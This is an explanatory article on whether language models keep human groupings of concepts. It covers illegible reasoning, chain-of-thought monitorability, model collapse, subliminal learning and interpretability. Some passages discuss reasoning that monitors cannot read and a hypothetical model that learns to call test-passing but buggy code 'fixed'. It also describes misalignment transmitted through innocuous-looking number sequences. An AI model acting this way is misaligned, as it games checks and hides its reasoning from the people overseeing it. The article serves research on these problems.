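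Models that reason in writing are somewhere in between. They are first trained on human text, but reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can take any form that helps the model reach that answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that an early version of its R1 model mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when training the released version, and found that this slightly reduced performance.

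Mixing languages is weak evidence that a model's concepts have changed. Bilingual people switch languages too, and the Chinese word for "acid" covers the same liquids as the English one. Some switches could bring in a different grouping, but still a human one, as when a Russian word for light blue appears in an English sentence.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model used English words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in its reasoning where their ordinary senses don't seem to fit. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the researcher who writes as nostalgebraist, describes a similar pattern on hard science questions, with o3's reasoning strange but readable at first and soon much harder to follow, while R1's is usually fluent throughout.

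### A result that came from faulty hosting

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper by a researcher known as Jozdien, had found that R1's reasoning was often unreadable too. R1 attempted 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read, with higher scores meaning harder. The average score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the attempts scored above 7. Some of the reasoning was a jumble of unrelated words and fragments.

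R1 is an open model, so many companies host it, and nostalgebraist suspected that the one used in the paper had set it up badly. Rerunning the experiment through a different company lowered the average score to about 2.3, and no attempt scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% instead of 36.6%. The improvement was greatest on the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, with wrong answers falling from 78% to 48%.

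Jozdien replied that this was convincing and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He still thinks some of its other results may hold, such as the evidence that models get some use out of unreadable reasoning. But the jumble in R1's reasoning is no longer good evidence that reinforcement learning produces a private language. It looks like the effect of damage that made the model worse at the task.

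The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that other efforts to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's models in open ones have also run into difficulty. It also points out limits to using a language model as the judge. In nostalgebraist's run, the three least readable attempts were mostly long-winded and full of chemical notation, which is a different problem from using words in a private sense.

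### Odd words, changed concepts and missing steps

Unusual reasoning can mean several different things, and only some of them bear on whether a model still groups things as people do.

A model may use odd words for ordinary concepts. If "overshadow" in o3's reasoning always meant "matter more than", a reader could learn this quickly, and the model's groupings would be as human as before.

Or a model's concepts may change, so that it treats different things as alike. The model might then use an odd word for a grouping that people have no name for, but it could also keep a familiar word and apply it differently. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever the software it repairs passes its tests might come to write "fixed" about any program that passes, including one that still has the bug in cases the tests don't cover. Its reasoning would still read well, and it would agree with human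 programmers about nearly every program in its training. This is a version of Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus in which the reward favours the deviant reading.

Reasoning that leaves out steps can also be hard to monitor, even if its words and concepts haven't changed. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) separately measure *legibility*, whether a person can follow the written reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model grade both for several leading models on difficult tests, and the scores were high. This is reassuring about what the models wrote on those tests, but a model that used "fixed" in the private sense could also score high, because a grader who read the word in its usual sense would find nothing wrong.

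*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines whether weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. This matters if cheap models are to monitor expensive ones, but it doesn't test human-likeness. A weaker model could easily follow a stronger one's reasoning if the two shared an odd usage that no person would understand.

To find out whether a concept has changed, researchers would have to test projection. For o3, they could collect the passages that contain "overshadow" and look for one ordinary phrase that fits them all. They could then substitute that phrase and let the model continue. If its answers stayed the same, the word was probably only slang. If no single phrase worked, they could check which new cases the model applies the word to, and whether those cases share anything people would recognise. Few people outside OpenAI could do this, because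 the company normally shows users only summaries of o3's reasoning. For a familiar word like "fixed", researchers could instead give the model programs that pass their tests but still have the bug, and see whether it calls them fixed.

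## What happens when models learn from text that models wrote?

Text from language models is spreading online, and developers also generate it on purpose to train new models. A model trained on such text learns human groupings second-hand, and its own output may train a third model. Small changes to the groupings could build up from one model to the next. A theory that psychologists developed to explain how languages change predicts where such a chain ends up.

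### Where a chain of learners settles

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where iterated learning leads if the learners, each taught by the one before, are *Bayesian*. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

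Here h is a hypothesis, such as a way of grouping things, and d is the examples the learner sees. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to these revised probabilities, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner.

Suppose a new word could stand for either of two groupings, A and B. Every learner has a prior of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner sees one example, which favours the teacher's grouping with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3.

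| The example favours | Probability that the learner picks A |
|---|---|
| A | (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.903 |
| B | (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.632 |

If the teacher held A, the learner picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822. If the teacher held B, the probability is 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713.

In a chain that starts with a teacher who holds B, the probability that a learner holds A is 0.713 in the first generation, 0.791 in the second and 0.799 in the third. If the first teacher holds A instead, the figures are 0.822, 0.802 and 0.800. Both chains settle at 0.8, the prior probability of A.

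Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens whatever the hypotheses are and however much data each learner gets, as long as the chain can't get permanently stuck on one hypothesis. Once the learners' hypotheses follow the prior, their examples follow P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h),

summed over all possible examples. So nothing changes from then on. The first teacher supplies evidence only once, while the prior has an effect in every generation.

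More data slows convergence to the prior. With ten examples per generation instead of one, a learner whose teacher held B picks A only 25% of the time, and the chain takes 12 generations instead of two to get within 0.01 of the prior. Language models train on far more than ten examples, so a chain of them could stay close to the original human teachers for a long time on groupings that text covers well. It should approach the prior sooner on groupings that text barely covers.

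For grue, the learner's prior determines the outcome immediately. Griffiths and Kalish borrow Quine's invented word "gavagai" and imagine two languages in which it covers different but overlapping sets of objects. An example on which the two languages agree leaves the learner's probabilities exactly at the prior. "Green" and "grue" agree on every example from before t, so no number of these examples can move the learner away from its prior.

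The result also depends on learners picking at random. In the example with one observation, a learner who always chose the most probable grouping would choose A every time, because A has a probability of 0.632 even after an example that favours B, so grouping B would disappear in one generation. Developers often generate text with settings that favour probable words, which puts language models somewhere between these two kinds of learner. The outcome also no longer depends only on the prior if each learner has several teachers, or if the structure of the world affects which examples learners see.

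Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including what the learner already knows about other subjects. A language model's prior about a new word therefore includes what the model learned from human text. If that prior is human-like, a chain of models could keep a human grouping, or even restore one that the first teacher lacked.

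### What GPT-4 expects before it sees any evidence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this theory to measure GPT-4's priors. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A computer then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next prompt asked about a man of that age. GPT-4 was not trained between prompts, so its parameters stayed the same. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps each, after which the predictions should follow GPT-4's prior for how long men live.

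They did the same for several other quantities that psychologists had already studied with human chains, such as poem lengths, film takings and cake baking times. In all six cases, the most common values from GPT-4 matched those from people. Both GPT-4's and people's estimates of how often a coin lands heads drifted towards values near 0 or 1.

The exception was how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, which people overestimate, apparently because they have modern lifespans in mind. GPT-4 gave more realistic figures. Its prior seems to reflect what people have written about pharaohs rather than what most people would guess. A model trained on human text can therefore lack a common human bias if the text contains better information than the average person remembers.

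The evidence that GPT-4's priors resemble human ones is fairly weak. The human results were available only as graphs, so Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye. They also tested whether the recovered priors could predict GPT-4's judgments about how strongly one thing causes another. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation was .86, compared with .85 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the gap was larger (.79 versus .72). The method also assumes that GPT-4 behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner, and none of these tasks involves similarity.

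### Colour words handed down through models

Colour naming involves similarity, and a human experiment provides a comparison. In 2013, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths taught people invented words for colours, starting from a random assignment of words to colour chips. Each person saw a few labelled chips and then named all 330, and the next person learned from a sample of those names. Over 13 generations, the random systems became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey, which covers 110 languages of non-industrialised societies.

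Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, repeated this with Google's Gemini 2.0 and three open models. They replaced each chip with three numbers between 0 and 1, as in "Features: [0.73, 0.13, 0.20] → Label: Tovo", and didn't tell the models that these were colours. They gave the model six examples for each word it was allowed to use (36 for a six-word system), then had it label all 330 chips.

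They scored each naming system by two quantities. Its *complexity* is the number of bits of information that a word carries about the colour the speaker had in mind. Its *accuracy* is how much a listener learns from the word about the actual colour. Using one word for everything is as simple as possible but tells the listener nothing. A system is efficient if it minimises

complexity − β × accuracy

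for some value of β, which sets how much accuracy is worth. The calculation of accuracy uses CIELAB, so efficiency is partly a measure of human-likeness.

All four models' colour-naming systems became more efficient and more like the languages in the survey, mostly within about four generations, as people's had. The models differed in how many distinctions survived. Gemini's chains ended with the same range of complexity as human languages, while the chains of Gemma, Llama and Qwen drifted towards very simple systems. Four smaller models did much worse. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with one word covering all colours, and the other ended with two words.

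This is good evidence about projection, at least for Gemini. The words are new, so the model can't have read how people use them, yet it extends them from a few examples to hundreds of other colours in a way that resembles human languages. Copying the label of the example with the nearest numbers wouldn't explain the result. Imel and Zaslavsky tested that strategy on the hardest condition, with 14 words, and Gemini's systems were more efficient and more like human languages than those produced by copying. The three open models did worse than the copying strategy.

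Two details limit how far the result generalises. Each prompt included the model's last ten answers, to imitate short-term memory, and without them the chains more often collapsed to very few words. Gemini also seems to have recognised the numbers as colours. When Imel and Zaslavsky described circles by two numbers, the radius and the angle of a line inside, Gemini did poorly until they showed it pictures. The researchers suggest that the web contains many colour codes but probably nothing that connects those pairs of numbers to how the circles look.

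Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias towards efficient categories and is not just imitating its training data. The invented words do rule out direct imitation, but the bias itself could come from human text, and Imel and Zaslavsky leave its origin open. Gemini developed efficient categories through transmission alone. The networks in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* had no human text to learn from and also needed pressure to communicate. Perhaps Gemini didn't need that pressure because it had already learned from languages that people shaped by communicating.

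Gemini's systems were also more efficient than those from the human chains, and more similar to the world's languages.

### Rare forms disappear first

In these chains, the models' parameters never changed. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported on chains in which each model instead trains on the previous model's output. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), such models can gradually lose information about the original human data, an effect researchers call *model collapse*.

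*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of error that build up as each generation of models learns from the last one's text. A finite sample misses some things, a model may be unable to represent everything in the sample, and training may not find the best version of the model. To illustrate the first, suppose one in every thousand of a model's mentions of birds is of a penguin. The chance that a sample of 1,000 mentions includes no penguins is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a bird that makes up one mention in a hundred, the chance is only about 1 in 23,000.

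If each model only reproduces the frequencies in its sample, penguins never reappear once they are missing from a sample. In the chain of Bayesian learners, grouping B could always return because every learner's prior gave it some probability. Losing rare cases would matter for similarity because common cases rarely show where a grouping ends. A model that learned only from text about robins and sparrows could learn how people usually talk about birds, but not whether they would call a penguin a bird.

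Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed the process over ten generations with two open models of 7 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them to write the next 50,000. They tracked 50 types of sentence construction, along with irregular verbs and other features.

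The rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared before plain statements did. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less frequent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

People also regularise rare forms when they learn a language, and Guo and colleagues found that the rate at which forms disappeared closely followed a published human curve (R² = 0.94). So the models' text moved away from human text in much the way that human learners would have moved it. Learning as people do is different from matching their current usage, since a chain of models that learned exactly as people do would still end up producing "wringed" if nobody corrected it.

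In a control that bears directly on the theory of iterated learning, they started some chains from artificial text with no irregular forms and measured how systematically similar meanings went with similar sentence structures. The scores began at 0.41 for natural text and 0.52 for artificial text, and after ten generations they were 0.31 and 0.33. By then the starting text made little difference to the score, as expected if the chains were approaching a prior.

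These results need independent confirmation, because all five of the researchers' predictions came true, with very large effects, from only five runs per condition. The settings for generating text also excluded the least probable continuations at every step, which would remove rare forms even if the models had learned them perfectly. The researchers measured verbs, constructions and word frequencies, so the results don't show whether the models' groupings of objects or colours changed.

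### Keeping human text in the mix

Collapse is most severe when each generation's text replaces the previous generation's. In practice, developers can keep training on old human text as they add new text written by models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues report that collapse does not occur when data accumulates in this way.

The chain with two groupings shows why human data helps. Suppose that all people hold B, the learners' prior favours A by 0.8 to 0.2, and each learner sees ten examples. With no people in the chain, the probability that a learner holds A settles at 0.80. It settles at 0.66 if a tenth of the learners are taught by a person instead of the previous learner, and at 0.38 if half are. A steady supply of human examples therefore keeps the chain between the prior and the human grouping, and a larger supply keeps it closer to the human grouping.

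Other researchers dispute how complete the protection is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when human and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture does worse than one trained only on human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found that regularly adding new human data prevents collapse. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A model that gets steadily worse is different from one that is only worse than it would have been otherwise, and Guo and colleagues mention a survey that found eight different definitions of model collapse in the literature.

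Whether models keep the human standard of similarity may depend more on new human text than on the total amount of human text. Old text records how people applied words to the things that existed when they wrote it. If models write most of the text about the next new kind of object, the word for it will come from models, and people may well adopt that word.

### Training with a check instead of human examples

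Guo and colleagues also tried selecting the text between generations. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no difference. When they kept the 70% that a larger model rated most useful for answering questions, drawing inferences and writing summaries, the score for systematic structure after ten generations was 0.48, compared with 0.31 without selection. They compare this result to human experiments in which languages keep their structure only if the learners also have to communicate.

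*Self-play* relies on a check of this kind. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, a language model invents programming problems, tries to solve them, and learns from whether running the code confirms its answers. It needs no human examples at this stage, though the model has already learned from human text. The check should prevent the kind of decay that Guo and colleagues saw, because garbled code doesn't run. But the check covers only what affects the result. A program works equally well whether its variables are named "price" and "total" or "owl" and "x7", so the score doesn't reward names that people would find natural.

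Developers can also replace much of the original training text with text generated by other models. Microsoft trained Phi-4, released in December 2024, largely on such text. Only one step separated the human text from the new model, far fewer than in the chains that collapse, and the developers could choose what to generate, including more text about atypical examples such as penguins. An odd-one-out test would still be needed to check whether such a model groups things as people do, because mathematics and programming scores don't measure this.

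### Cats in the numbers

In the examples so far, models have learned things from each other that a person could find in the text, such as a word for a colour or the past tense of "wring". Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that models can also learn things that a person could not find there. They told a model, the *teacher*, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the *student*, on the sequences alone. The student developed the same preference, an effect the researchers named *subliminal learning*.

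*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the number sequences that a teacher model writes and a student model trains on. When asked for its favourite animal after training, the student can say more than "cat"; one reply was "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the share of answers that named owls rose from 12% to 60%. They also passed on misalignment through numbers from a teacher they had fine-tuned on insecure code, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

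The trait passed mainly when teacher and student started from the same weights. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. If the numbers had contained a code for "owl" that any capable model could learn, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too.

Cloud and colleagues explain this by how training changes a model's parameters. Imagine a model with only two parameters, a and b. Its preference for cats equals a, and its tendency to write high numbers equals a + b. Someone raises the teacher's a by 1, which strengthens its preference for cats and also makes it write higher numbers. The student starts with the teacher's original a and b and trains only on the numbers. To match them, training has to raise the student's a + b by 1, and the standard method splits the change equally between the two parameters.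 The student's a goes up by 0.5, so its preference for cats increases although its training data never mentioned cats. In a student with different starting weights, other parameters might control the numbers, and changing them might not affect its preference for cats.

They also prove a general version for a teacher that has moved only slightly from the shared starting point. Let Δ be the teacher's change in parameters, J the table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter, and η the size of a training step. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is η JᵀJΔ. The extent to which this points in the teacher's direction is

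Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. So the step can't take the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In the example with two parameters, Δ is (1, 0) and J is (1, 1), so the step is η(1, 1).

The proof doesn't quite cover the experiment with animals, because a teacher that is only instructed to love cats has the same parameters as the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a mechanism that would fit this case better. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. An instruction to love cats might act like such a vector, and the student could learn to reproduce the vector.

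*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If that is right, students trained without LoRA may be much less affected. This would be hard to check for OpenAI's models, which show the effect reliably, because the company doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits more than half the time by imitating outputs of its teacher that had nothing to do with digits.

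Models can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher learned to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, nearly halfway to the teacher's 95.2%. The student could already count letters a little, so the answers may have strengthened an existing skill rather than taught a new one.

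People who read the number sequences see nothing about cats in them, and reading more carefully wouldn't help. When Cloud and colleagues put the sequences in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't acquire the trait either. The numbers carry information about cats only in combination with a particular set of weights. Two sequences that look equally random to a person can therefore affect a student model quite differently, and no filter based on what people see in the text would separate them.

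The effect on inherited groupings depends on which model wrote the text. A model fine-tuned on text from another version of the same model could pick up that version's own ways of grouping things along with the human ones. Text from an unrelated model should mostly pass on what a person could also learn by reading it.

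## Which groupings in language models are not human ones?

A *model-specific grouping* is a way of treating things as alike that a model uses and people do not. An extreme example is the set of number sequences that pass a preference for cats from one model to another, which share something no reader can see. Other candidates are easier to examine because they show up in a model's answers or its internal activity. The best documented one also involves numbers.

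### Numbers as strings of digits

"911" can be a quantity, one more than 910, or a string of digits to dial. Text contains both uses, and in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested how these uses affect which numbers models treat as similar. They asked six models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, without saying in what respect.

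The researchers compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One treats the numbers as quantities:

distance = 1 − exp(−|ln x − ln y|).

For numbers above zero, this distance is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, so 1 and 2 are much further apart than 101 and 102. People's sense of magnitude also gets less precise as numbers grow. The other measure, the *Levenshtein distance*, is the smallest number of single-digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one number into the other. The researchers converted each distance into a similarity by dividing it by the largest distance in the set and subtracting the result from 1.

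| Pair | Similarity as quantities | Digits to change | Similarity as strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199, 200 | 0.995 | 3 | 0 |
| 199, 919 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 199, 999 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.67 |

On average, similarity as quantities explained about 61% of the variation in the models' ratings, and adding similarity as strings raised this to 73%. The balance differed a lot between models. For the larger Llama, quantities alone explained 78% and strings alone 11%, while for GPT-4o the figures were 43% and 36%.

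Context changed the influence of the digits but didn't remove it. When the prompt wrapped each number in "int()", which programmers use for whole numbers, strings added about 8 percentage points to what quantities explained, instead of 12. With "str()", which marks a string, they added 21. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, which makes the quantities harder to work out, strings explained slightly more of the larger Llama's ratings than quantities did.

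In these six models, every number up to 999 is a single token, so the model receives 199 and 919 as two separate symbols that don't show their digits. It must have learned from text that they share digits and that shared digits sometimes matter, as they do in phone numbers and product codes. Longer numbers are different, because a model may receive them in arbitrary pieces, and trouble telling which digits belong together was probably part of why models fail on long sums. For numbers up to 999, the input format plays a smaller part, by using one symbol for both the quantity and the string of digits.

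To see whether this affects decisions, Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose the test tube whose concentration was closest to a target. For a target of 785 parts per million, the options were 791, the correct answer, and 685, which differs from the target by only one digit. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit ones. The larger Llama did so 11% and 19% of the time. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02% and 0.41%), although string similarity had explained far more of its similarity ratings than of the larger Llama's. So a model can rate two numbers as similar and still distinguish them when a task depends on their values.

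The researchers didn't ask people for ratings. People might also say that 199 and 919 are somewhat alike, since the question doesn't specify the kind of similarity. Customers respond to digits as well as amounts, which is why shops price things at 199 instead of 200. Few people who understood the task would choose 685 over 791, but even that mistake comes from a grouping that people use, though they wouldn't use it here.

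Tokens did cause an older case. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 couldn't repeat certain strings, such as a Reddit member's username, which it replaced with the word "distribute". Each of these strings had its own token but apparently almost never appeared in the training text, so training probably left their embeddings close to where they started and close to one another. If so, the model treated unrelated strings alike because it had learned almost nothing about any of them.

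### Years around a reference point

Years are numbers, but people also place them in relation to the present. In *The Other Mind*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Yao and colleagues asked twelve models how similar the years in each pair from 1525 to 2524 are. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

The researchers proposed that a model measures years from a reference point R near the present. For two years x and y on the same side of R, the distance is

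|ln |R − x| − ln |R − y||.

(If the years are on opposite sides, the minus sign between the logarithms becomes a plus.) The table compares this with a plain logarithmic distance, using 2025 for R.

| Pair | Years before 2025 | Plain logarithmic distance | Distance using the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600, 1650 | 425 and 375 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| 1960, 2010 | 65 and 15 | 0.025 | 1.466 |

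The two members of each pair are fifty years apart. Both pairs are about equally close when measured by plain distance, but the recent pair is almost twelve times as far apart as the other when measured by distance from a reference point.

The second distance predicted most models' ratings of years better than the alternatives did, and the pattern was clearer in larger models. *The Other Mind* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that the plain logarithmic distance usually predicted ratings best when the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years". So the models don't just treat years like any other numbers. Some of the larger open models also contain a small set of neurons (single units of the network) that respond more to years than to other numbers. These neurons are least active around one year and become more active for years further from it in either direction.

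It's less clear which year a model uses as its reference point. Li and colleagues fixed it at 2025 for every model, because letting it vary generally gave results they couldn't interpret. A good fit with 2025 doesn't rule out 2010, since moving the reference point by fifteen years hardly changes the distances between remote years. They also looked for the five-year stretch that each model separated most sharply. The result was fairly clear for only five models: 2010 for the largest Llama, 2011 for Gemini, 2012 and 2020 for two sizes of Qwen, and 2024 for GPT-4o. They warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates.

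No people rated the years, despite the paper's subtitle, *How Language Models Exhibit Human Temporal Cognition*. The general pattern does seem familiar, because most people today would probably say that 1960 and 2010 differ more than 1600 and 1650 do. But a model's reference point could differ from a person's, because a person's present moves forward every year, while the model's reference point, if it comes from its training text, stops moving when training ends.

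The text seems to be at least partly responsible. Li and colleagues also examined three models built only to produce embeddings, and in these too the years of the distant past and future bunched together. Future years were especially close, probably because text describes few events that would distinguish 2310 from 2340. The twelve models likewise rated future years as more alike than past ones. People have no more information about future years than the models do, so they might well rate them the same way. Li and colleagues argue that models could develop alien ways of thinking that people can't anticipate, but their results on years are not an example.

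### Synonyms only for a model

Words that people find unrelated could be close in meaning for a model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found possible examples by teaching new words to the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They added one token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding. Each training example consisted of a question, a request for "a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer with a certain quality, such as being a single sentence long. The training made such answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual answers.

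They scored each new word by how much of the difference between the model's usual answers and the training examples it produced:

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a word that brought Gemma's average down to 22 would close half the gap between them. Across seven qualities, including length, flattery and wrongness, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average.

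The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new words. In an early experiment with single-sentence answers, one synonym was "lack", which shortened answers even though it looked like a mistake. When the researchers asked the original model for "a lack answer", the average length fell to 15.8 sentences, which closes 65% of the gap. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

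"Lack" may even be a better description of what Gemma learned than the researchers' own phrase. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt says that explicitly asking for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

Later experiments were more systematic, and the table shows some of the synonyms and how much of the gap each closed. To initialize a new word's embedding, the researchers copied the embedding of an ordinary word that had nothing to do with the quality.

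| Quality of the answers | Starting word | Synonyms that Gemma gave |
|---|---|---|
| Short | accurate | exact 36%, precise 48%, accurate 27%, identical 57% |
| A single sentence | accurate | statement 86%, declaration 51%, record 0%, text 60% |
| Flattering | single | unmatched 17%, unrivaled 25%, uncommon 10%, unique 17% |
| Wrong | single | small 14%, tiny 24%, little 14%, mini 14% |
| Full of the word "like" | single | solitary 2%, lone 1%, isolated 1%, single 5% |

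Many of these are synonyms of the starting word, such as "exact" and "precise" for "accurate", or "solitary" and "lone" for "single". The new embedding had apparently kept some of the starting word's meaning, and Gemma was describing that part. The words related to "single" have almost no effect on how often the model writes "like", so they aren't synonyms of the new word even for the model. Others do have an effect, but they might affect people's writing in the same way. Someone who had to write "an unrivaled answer" might well be a little effusive, and a precise answer is often short.

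This doesn't explain "lack", which isn't a synonym of "accurate". The model also doesn't shorten its answer whenever the request contains an odd noun, since "record" had no effect. But the researchers relied on their own judgment that "lack" is odd. People asked to write "a lack answer" without further explanation might also leave out most of the answer. The effect also appeared in Gemini, so the link isn't peculiar to one set of weights, though Google developed both models and may have trained them on similar text.

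Hewitt and colleagues also had Gemma answer a dozen questions about each new word, and used another model to turn the replies into a written instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, so ordinary English could express most of what the new words had come to mean. That isn't very surprising, because people had chosen and named all seven qualities. The experiments could reveal odd links between words, but not a quality that only a model detects.

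One further experiment came closer to a non-human grouping, because a model defined it rather than people. The researchers taught Gemma a new word for answers that a Gemini model gives a higher probability than a reference answer. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But much of this difference may have come from the answers being shorter. When the researchers asked only for short answers, using the new word for "short", 72% qualified. When they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short and 24% qualified.

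### What a model can put into words

Researchers also look for groupings directly in a model's internal activity. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each embedding h as a sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a *feature*, and each a is a number, zero or higher, that gives the feature's strength. Training keeps the error small but also penalises the total strength, so only a few features are active for any one word. If the same feature is active on two passages, the model represents them as alike in some respect. A researcher, or more often another language model, labels a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and guessing what they have in common.

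Some features have a clear label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others don't. Counting the ones that don't is hard because the researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder learns, and a vague enough label will fit almost any feature.

A model may also have groupings that it can't describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, examines this in several versions of Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in its internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They use the term *J-space* for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. The model's reports of what it is thinking seem to come from this part. After Claude had silently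 chosen a sport, the researchers replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby.

They then split Claude's representations of many concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among Claude's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in only 5%.

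The features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, like a word's part of speech, so they don't show that 93% of what Claude knows about a concept is alien. The method also considers only single-token words, so it probably misses some of what Claude can report.

Some of what lies outside the J-space also concerns entirely human groupings, such as languages. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes an example in which Claude read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Claude must therefore also represent the language outside the J-space, and it uses that representation for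 writing but not for answering questions.

Claude can sometimes report such information if asked. When it continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-space. If someone asks Claude how many characters are in a line, numbers do appear there, and its answer depends on them.

### When is a grouping a model's own?

The example of line length also shows that a feature nobody has managed to label may still match a human concept. Suppose a researcher found a feature that tracks the number of characters since the last line break, but didn't know what it tracked. The passages where it was most active might be about anything from cookery to tax law, and the researcher might give up on labelling it. But the pattern would be obvious as soon as someone suggested counting characters.

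People can also learn new concepts. Schut and colleagues (2025) found chess concepts in AlphaZero that went beyond human play, then showed examples of them to four grandmasters, who got better at solving positions of that kind. Before the lesson, these concepts would have looked like model-specific groupings. No one has tried such a lesson with the chess network whose later layers seemed to move away from human concepts.

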